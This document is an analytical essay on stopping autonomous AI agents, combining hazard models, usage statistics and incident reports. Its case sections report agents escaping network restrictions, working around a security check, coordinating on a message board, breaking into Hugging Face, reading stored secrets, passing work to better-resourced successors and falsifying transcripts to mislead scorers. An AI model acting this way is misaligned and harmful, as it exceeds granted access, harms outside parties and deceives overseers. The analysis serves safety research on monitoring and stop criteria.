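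Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, argues for recording safe stopping separately. He defines it as the agent declaring a task infeasible or handing it to a person, then doing nothing further. In his model, an attempt at a task ends the run if the agent completes the task within its limits, stops safely, or does something outside its limits. Otherwise the agent tries again. A monitor that can end the run adds a fourth way for it to end.

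The three endings compete, since whichever comes first rules out the others. If the chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, then over an unlimited number of attempts

chance of breaking a limit = e / (s + g + e + d)

where, for each attempt, e is the chance of breaking a limit, s of completing the task, g of stopping safely, and d of a monitor ending the run.

On an impossible task, s is zero. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking a limit at each attempt, and no chance of stopping, will eventually break one. Adding a 4% chance of stopping safely at each attempt lowers the eventual risk to 20%. Within 50 attempts, the risk is about 40% without safe stopping and 18% with it. Safe stopping makes less difference in short runs. To keep the risk at 10% or below, the group could allow 10 attempts to the agent that never stops and 13 to the one that sometimes does.

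The chance of each outcome probably changes during a run, for example if an agent becomes more likely to try a forbidden route after several failures. Bouke's general version allows for this, but it requires records of what happened at each attempt, which few studies keep. He examined 102 agent safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026, and none reported everything the model requires. Eighty-seven recorded actions outside the agent's limits or other rule violations, 26 treated safe stopping as a result in its own right, and only 20 did both. Seventy-nine counted running out of budget as an ordinary failure.

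ImpossibleBench, one of the evaluations, uses coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Bouke reports that giving agents a way to abort reduced cheating from 54% to 9%, but the benchmark didn't record the aborts. A separate record of them could show how often agents used the option and whether they also gave up on tasks they could have done.

An agent can stop itself only if the harness lets it end the run. Suppose the lecture agent concludes that no speaker will come and reports this to the group. If the harness wakes it every 30 minutes with the original instruction, it will start writing to strangers again. The group should give the agent a way to end the run permanently, and record when the agent uses it.

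If each of 20 agents has a 2% chance of breaking a limit and the agents fail independently, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. Bouke warns against assuming independence, because agents may share a model or a difficult task. In runs where one agent continued from another's work, Zhao and colleagues found that both agents broke the policy about four times as often as independent failures would predict. A violation by one agent is therefore a good reason to pause the others that work with it.

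### Stop switches and unnecessary access

Popovski objected that a big red button distracts organisations from limiting what their agents can do. An agent that has a password it doesn't need can do damage before anyone presses the button, and taking the password away takes almost no effort. Popovski may well be right about how managers divide their attention, but a stop may still be useful after they have limited access, because the two measures address different failures.

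Bouke's model splits the chance of breaking a limit into two parts: how often the agent tries something outside its limits, and how often the surrounding systems let the attempt succeed. Permissions and isolation mainly reduce the second part. A monitor that ends the run changes neither part but reduces the number of attempts the agent can make.

Suppose an agent working on an impossible task tries to exceed its limits in 2% of attempts, and half of those tries succeed. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. If tighter permissions let only one in twenty of those tries succeed, the risk falls to about 10%. A monitor with a 9% chance of ending the run at each attempt also reduces it to about 10%. Together, the two measures reduce it to about 1%. The monitor has the bigger drawback, because if it interrupted useful work just as often, it would end about 60% of runs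 that needed ten attempts.

The lecture agent needs its mailbox, so removing unnecessary access would not have prevented the false co-host, though stopping the agent limits how many guests read about it. The agent does not need an old password to the group's shared drive. With that password, it could delete a folder in its first second on the drive, before any stop could take effect. The group can prevent this only by making sure the agent never has the password.

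## What live agent runs and incident records show

In the invented 300-action lecture run, 33 actions had no exact undo. Agents in real use seem to take such actions less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public API. A Claude model read each call in context and judged its risk, degree of human involvement, and reversibility. It rated about 8,000 calls (0.8%), such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible.

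Irreversible actions can be rare per action and still be likely over a whole run. At a rate of 0.8%, a run of 300 actions would contain 2.4 irreversible ones on average, and the chance of at least one would be 91% if the actions were independent. The lecture agent's rate would be well above 0.8%, because its job is to write to people, while nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many small edits.

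The 0.8% figure comes from a model's ratings of single actions, and Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions. A calendar entry, for example, looks reversible even if other software has already acted on it. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff also could not read the underlying data to check each rating. Some of the calls probably came from tests with imaginary customers, which would make the true rate of permanent effects lower.

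If the figure is roughly right, approving permanent actions beforehand should take little time, because somebody would have to review only two or three requests in an average 300-action run. The hard part is getting software to identify those actions, as Waghmare and Sufi found when they tried to label tools.

A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the sampled calls. If the same share held for irreversible calls, more than 2,000 of those had no human involved. The number could easily be higher, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%).

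### How people interrupt an agent

Anthropic could follow complete sessions only in Claude Code, its own programming agent. By default, users approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval for everything. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did it more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

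People seem to move from checking actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. This suits programming, where a user can usually reverse a bad edit, but not the lecture agent as well, because interrupting it ten seconds after it sends an email doesn't unsend the email.

People most often interrupted Claude to supply technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Preventing harm is not among the five reasons Anthropic lists, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. Most interruptions weren't emergencies, so the 9% shouldn't be read as the rate at which people use a kill switch.

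Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. In 11% of these stops, it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and the data can't show whether it is.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. At 20 actions a minute, the speed assumed earlier, an agent takes 15 actions in a median turn and 900 in a 45-minute one. At the average rate, about seven of those 900 would be irreversible.

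Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its data support the conclusion for routine edits, but they aren't evidence against requiring approval for the few actions that nobody can reverse.

### Why most harmful systems kept running

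*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines what happens after an AI system has begun to cause harm. It uses 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms, as it stood in May 2026. Claude and Codex, AI models from rival companies, coded each report separately. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

Perez counts an incident as stopped only if something interrupted the system while the harm was under way. In 2016, a security robot knocked into a small child in a California shopping mall and drove on once its path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counts the incident as not stopped because the collision was already over.

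By this definition, 972 incidents, or 80%, had no stop. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system by pressing a switch or using a legal power, but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but the legal authority or the technology for it was missing. In 506 of these, the technology existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make someone else use it. In the remaining 126, engineers would first have had to build the technology.

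Across the whole database, the usual gap was the legal authority to stop a system, but for agentic systems it was the technology. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, a definition that includes self-driving cars and patrol robots. Of 35 agentic cases in which a stop was possible but missing, 30 lacked the technology and 5 lacked the authority.

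Subtracting the stopped incidents and those with no available stop from the published total also gives the number where a stop was available but nobody used it, which Perez doesn't emphasise.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available, not used | Stop possible but missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 (18%) | 190 (22%) | 538 (61%) |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 (23%) | 103 (49%) | 59 (28%) |
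| Agentic | 120 | 38 (32%) | 47 (39%) | 35 (29%) |

For agents, the most common outcome was that somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. The exact numbers are uncertain because the two coding models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% of incidents, and the distinction between "not used" and "missing" was among the hardest to make. The classification by autonomy was even less reliable, although Perez resolved the disagreements about agents. The gap between 30 and 5 is more reliable, since about a dozen of the 35 cases would have to be reclassified to close it.

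The incidents also differ from the lecture experiment. Two-thirds of the agentic cases involved physical harm, and only 6 of the 30 technical gaps concerned software agents. The legal finding is also open to question, because the coding rules classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal problem. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is detecting such content would class many of the 506 cases as technical.

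Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off built into the system. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the other 34. An order can be hard to carry out precisely. According to Perez, the US government told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

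In only two of the 1,213 incidents did a system resist being stopped. In 2022, a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept returning to an unwanted topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The database copy is from May 2026, so it doesn't include incidents from that summer.

### A pause during limited use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited, monitored use of the company's long-running model revealed failures that its tests had missed.

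In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to keep it offline, whereas earlier models had given up.

OpenAI soon closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. The post seems to have harmed nobody, since it contained a useful training method. If it had contained a password or a customer's data, closing it would have been too late to stop others from seeing them.

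In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model worked around it and openly told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concludes that steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. This is a reason for the lecture group to read a day's messages together instead of approving each one separately.

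OpenAI paused access because of incidents like these. Its account mentions no preset criterion for pausing and gives no dates for the pause, so outsiders can't tell how long the decision took. The restart is better documented. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added the session monitor described earlier. Then it replayed some of the old situations and restored limited access.

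One of the actions the monitor missed in the replay was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI rated the action low in severity, which seems to be partly because of that lucky timeout. A safety test should probably rate an action by what it would have done if it had succeeded, since the next such command may not time out.

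OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since access returned. The post appeared on 20 July 2026, the same day the company's security staff found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't refute the claim, which was only about renewed use of the long-running model. But OpenAI could report only what it had looked for, and it wasn't yet looking closely enough at its evaluations.

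### From odd messages in May to a break-in in July

The Hugging Face attack grew out of ExploitGym, an evaluation that asks agents to exploit flaws in test software. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards used in its products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, from August 2026, gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
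|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file | – |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet by a route nobody had approved | An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the research network | A monitor raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Their activity overloaded a shared server | Responders found that agents had gained control of the server, and took it offline |
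| 7 July | – | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and removed them |
| 19 July | Agents gained wide access to OpenAI's own systems | A monitor raised an alert at 12:03, and staff began stopping runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

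The first signs came from ordinary training tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't open the linked files it needed to complete a spreadsheet tried to get around the network restrictions. A few days later, another agent searched Hugging Face for a missing protein file using a stranger's access token that had been exposed online. OpenAI hadn't meant to set impossible tasks, but a harmless assignment can still affect outsiders if something the agent needs is missing.

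Impossible tasks also caused much of the later trouble. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up, and that agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. This is the situation in Bouke's model, where an agent that never stops safely eventually breaks a limit.

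A tighter limit on effort would probably have helped, though it would also have hidden what the models could do with more time. Another weakness of limiting each agent separately is that a project can continue after one agent's budget runs out. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that started the board passed its work on to a successor with more resources as its own computing budget ran down.

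### The alert of 27 June

Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI staff had already responded to a working alarm, traced the activity to ExploitGym and learned that agents were using the server to exchange messages. A stop was available, in Perez's terms, but staff advised that it wasn't required and nobody stopped the run.

OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. The traffic may have looked less alarming than an outside attack once staff knew it came from the company's own test. In August, OpenAI was still working out which kinds of behaviour require escalation and who is allowed to pause an activity, which suggests that on-call staff in June had no precise rule to apply.

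A stopping criterion such as "pause any evaluation whose agents exchange messages outside the approved tool" might have changed that decision, though better detection would not have. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule might also have changed it, because staff couldn't have shown that the alert was false. But somebody would first have had to classify a network scan as a likely violation of a critical security boundary.

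After the server failed, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server, closed the known weaknesses and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Although these repairs were sensible, agents found another way out within about a day of the restart on 7 July.

The repairs addressed the agents' route out but not their behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. A restart condition about behaviour would have required evidence that agents had stopped trying to leave, or that staff would notice at once if they tried. There was a warning even before the evaluations resumed, when agents tried and failed three times on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server.

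### Who noticed the break-in

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected it "earlier this week". The agents had first obtained internal data early on the previous Saturday, so detection probably took two to four days. Hugging Face's monitoring used a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise.

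Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials without knowing whose agents they were. It could shut them out of its own systems, but it couldn't stop them at their source or ask anyone else to. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

Safeguards on other companies' commercial models also slowed down the victim, Hugging Face. They blocked its requests to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events because the requests contained real attack material. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The lecture group is unlikely to need this, but any organisation that may have to investigate an agent should check beforehand that its tools will not block the evidence.

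OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July, too late to protect Hugging Face. The agents had first obtained Hugging Face's internal data eight and a half days earlier, and the break-in had ended six days earlier. The attack wound down partly because of Hugging Face's own defences and partly because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say they don't know why those runs ended.

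A separate episode on its own systems finally alerted OpenAI. Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of one of the machines underlying the test environment. If the alert had paged staff immediately, a pause would have been due by 12:33 under the later 30-minute rule, about two hours before either of these happened.

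Stopping all the related work took much longer than stopping the first run. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family involved, but on 29 July staff found one more version still in use. OpenAI announced Control Room, its central stop system, later that year.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident in detail, and the events of 27 June show that an alert leads to a stop only if someone acts on it.

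### What stayed after the clean-up

At Hugging Face, agents ran their own code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data to public locations. Staff can disable a stolen password by replacing it, but they can't make copied code private again or be sure that nobody else found the data while it was public. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets its users rely on. Such tampering would have spread the damage much further.

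On its own systems, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. Such clean-ups have to be thorough. The agents that caused the 19 July alert came from a different internal model, but they regained administrator access partly by using material that earlier agents had left on the server. The lecture group's reminder program poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

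Rebuilding the server also couldn't remove what the model had learned. The agents that started the new message board in July came from a model that had been in training while the earlier board and the unapproved internet access existed. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour, which made it more common. When an agent is learning during an experiment, fully undoing the experiment also means going back to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI didn't lock the model away until late July.

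### The cases compared

*Agents of Chaos* belongs in the same comparison, although Ash's mail reset did little damage. The study invited people to try to break the agents, so an odd result was no reason to end it.

| Case | Criterion set beforehand | Who noticed | Time until the stop | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agents of Chaos*, Ash's mail reset | None known beyond the planned length | The agent's owner | The study lasted two weeks | An outside agent's reaction to Ash's post |
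| OpenAI's long-running model | None published | OpenAI, during monitored use | Not published | Contest entries that used the model's post |
| ExploitGym, alert of 27 June | None published | OpenAI's monitoring tool | 8 days, until the server went offline | Behaviour the model had learned in training |
| Hugging Face break-in | None published | Hugging Face | 8.5 days, until OpenAI began stopping runs | Copies of private code and data |
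| OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | None published | OpenAI's monitoring tool | 5.5 hours after the alert | Little, if staff replaced every exposed key |

None of the cases in the table has a published criterion about harm that somebody wrote before the run and then applied, so they can't show how well such criteria work. In several cases, though, a person or tool had already noticed the problem, and a criterion could have used that observation as a trigger.

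### Who wrote the record

Like the older disasters, these cases leave out most of the runs that someone stopped in time. Suppose 100 agent runs start to go wrong and people stop 80 of them before any harm. If 5% of the stopped runs and 90% of the 20 failures become public, the public record contains 4 stops and 18 failures. A reader would conclude that people stop 4 of every 22 such runs, or 18%, although the true figure is 80%. These numbers are invented, but they give nearly the same stop rate that Perez found. Perez recognises the problem and notes that the database includes some near-harms, which only partly corrects for it.

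The cases above also come mainly from OpenAI, which has published more about its failures than most companies. Treating it as uniquely careless on that basis would discourage others from publishing theirs. TechRadar's count of roughly 30 disclosed accounts from four companies suggests that the problem is wider, but we can't calculate a rate from it because nobody has published how many runs those companies started.

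The main outside check comes from Wijk and Cotra of the research organisation METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They confirmed that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 had joined the attack, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

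OpenAI chose the period Wijk and colleagues could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. They state that, apart from cases they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge weighing the risk that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, because there was so much material.

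The outside account differs from OpenAI's on at least the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online so that they could cheat, while Wijk and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the automatic scoring worked. The difference affects which criterion would have caught the attack, since a rule against fetching answers might not cover an agent that is investigating how it is scored.

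Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, apparently to mislead the scorer. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Both can be true if they refer to different records. Either way, researchers should base a stopping criterion on logs that the agent can't write to.

The investigators were not asked to check OpenAI's own report, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of 27 June, the most useful part of the record for anyone who writes stopping rules. The account is probably reliable, since a company has little reason to invent a missed chance to prevent an attack. But without the reasoning behind the advice, other laboratories can't tell whether the staff lacked a rule, misread the evidence or thought the drawbacks of stopping were too great.
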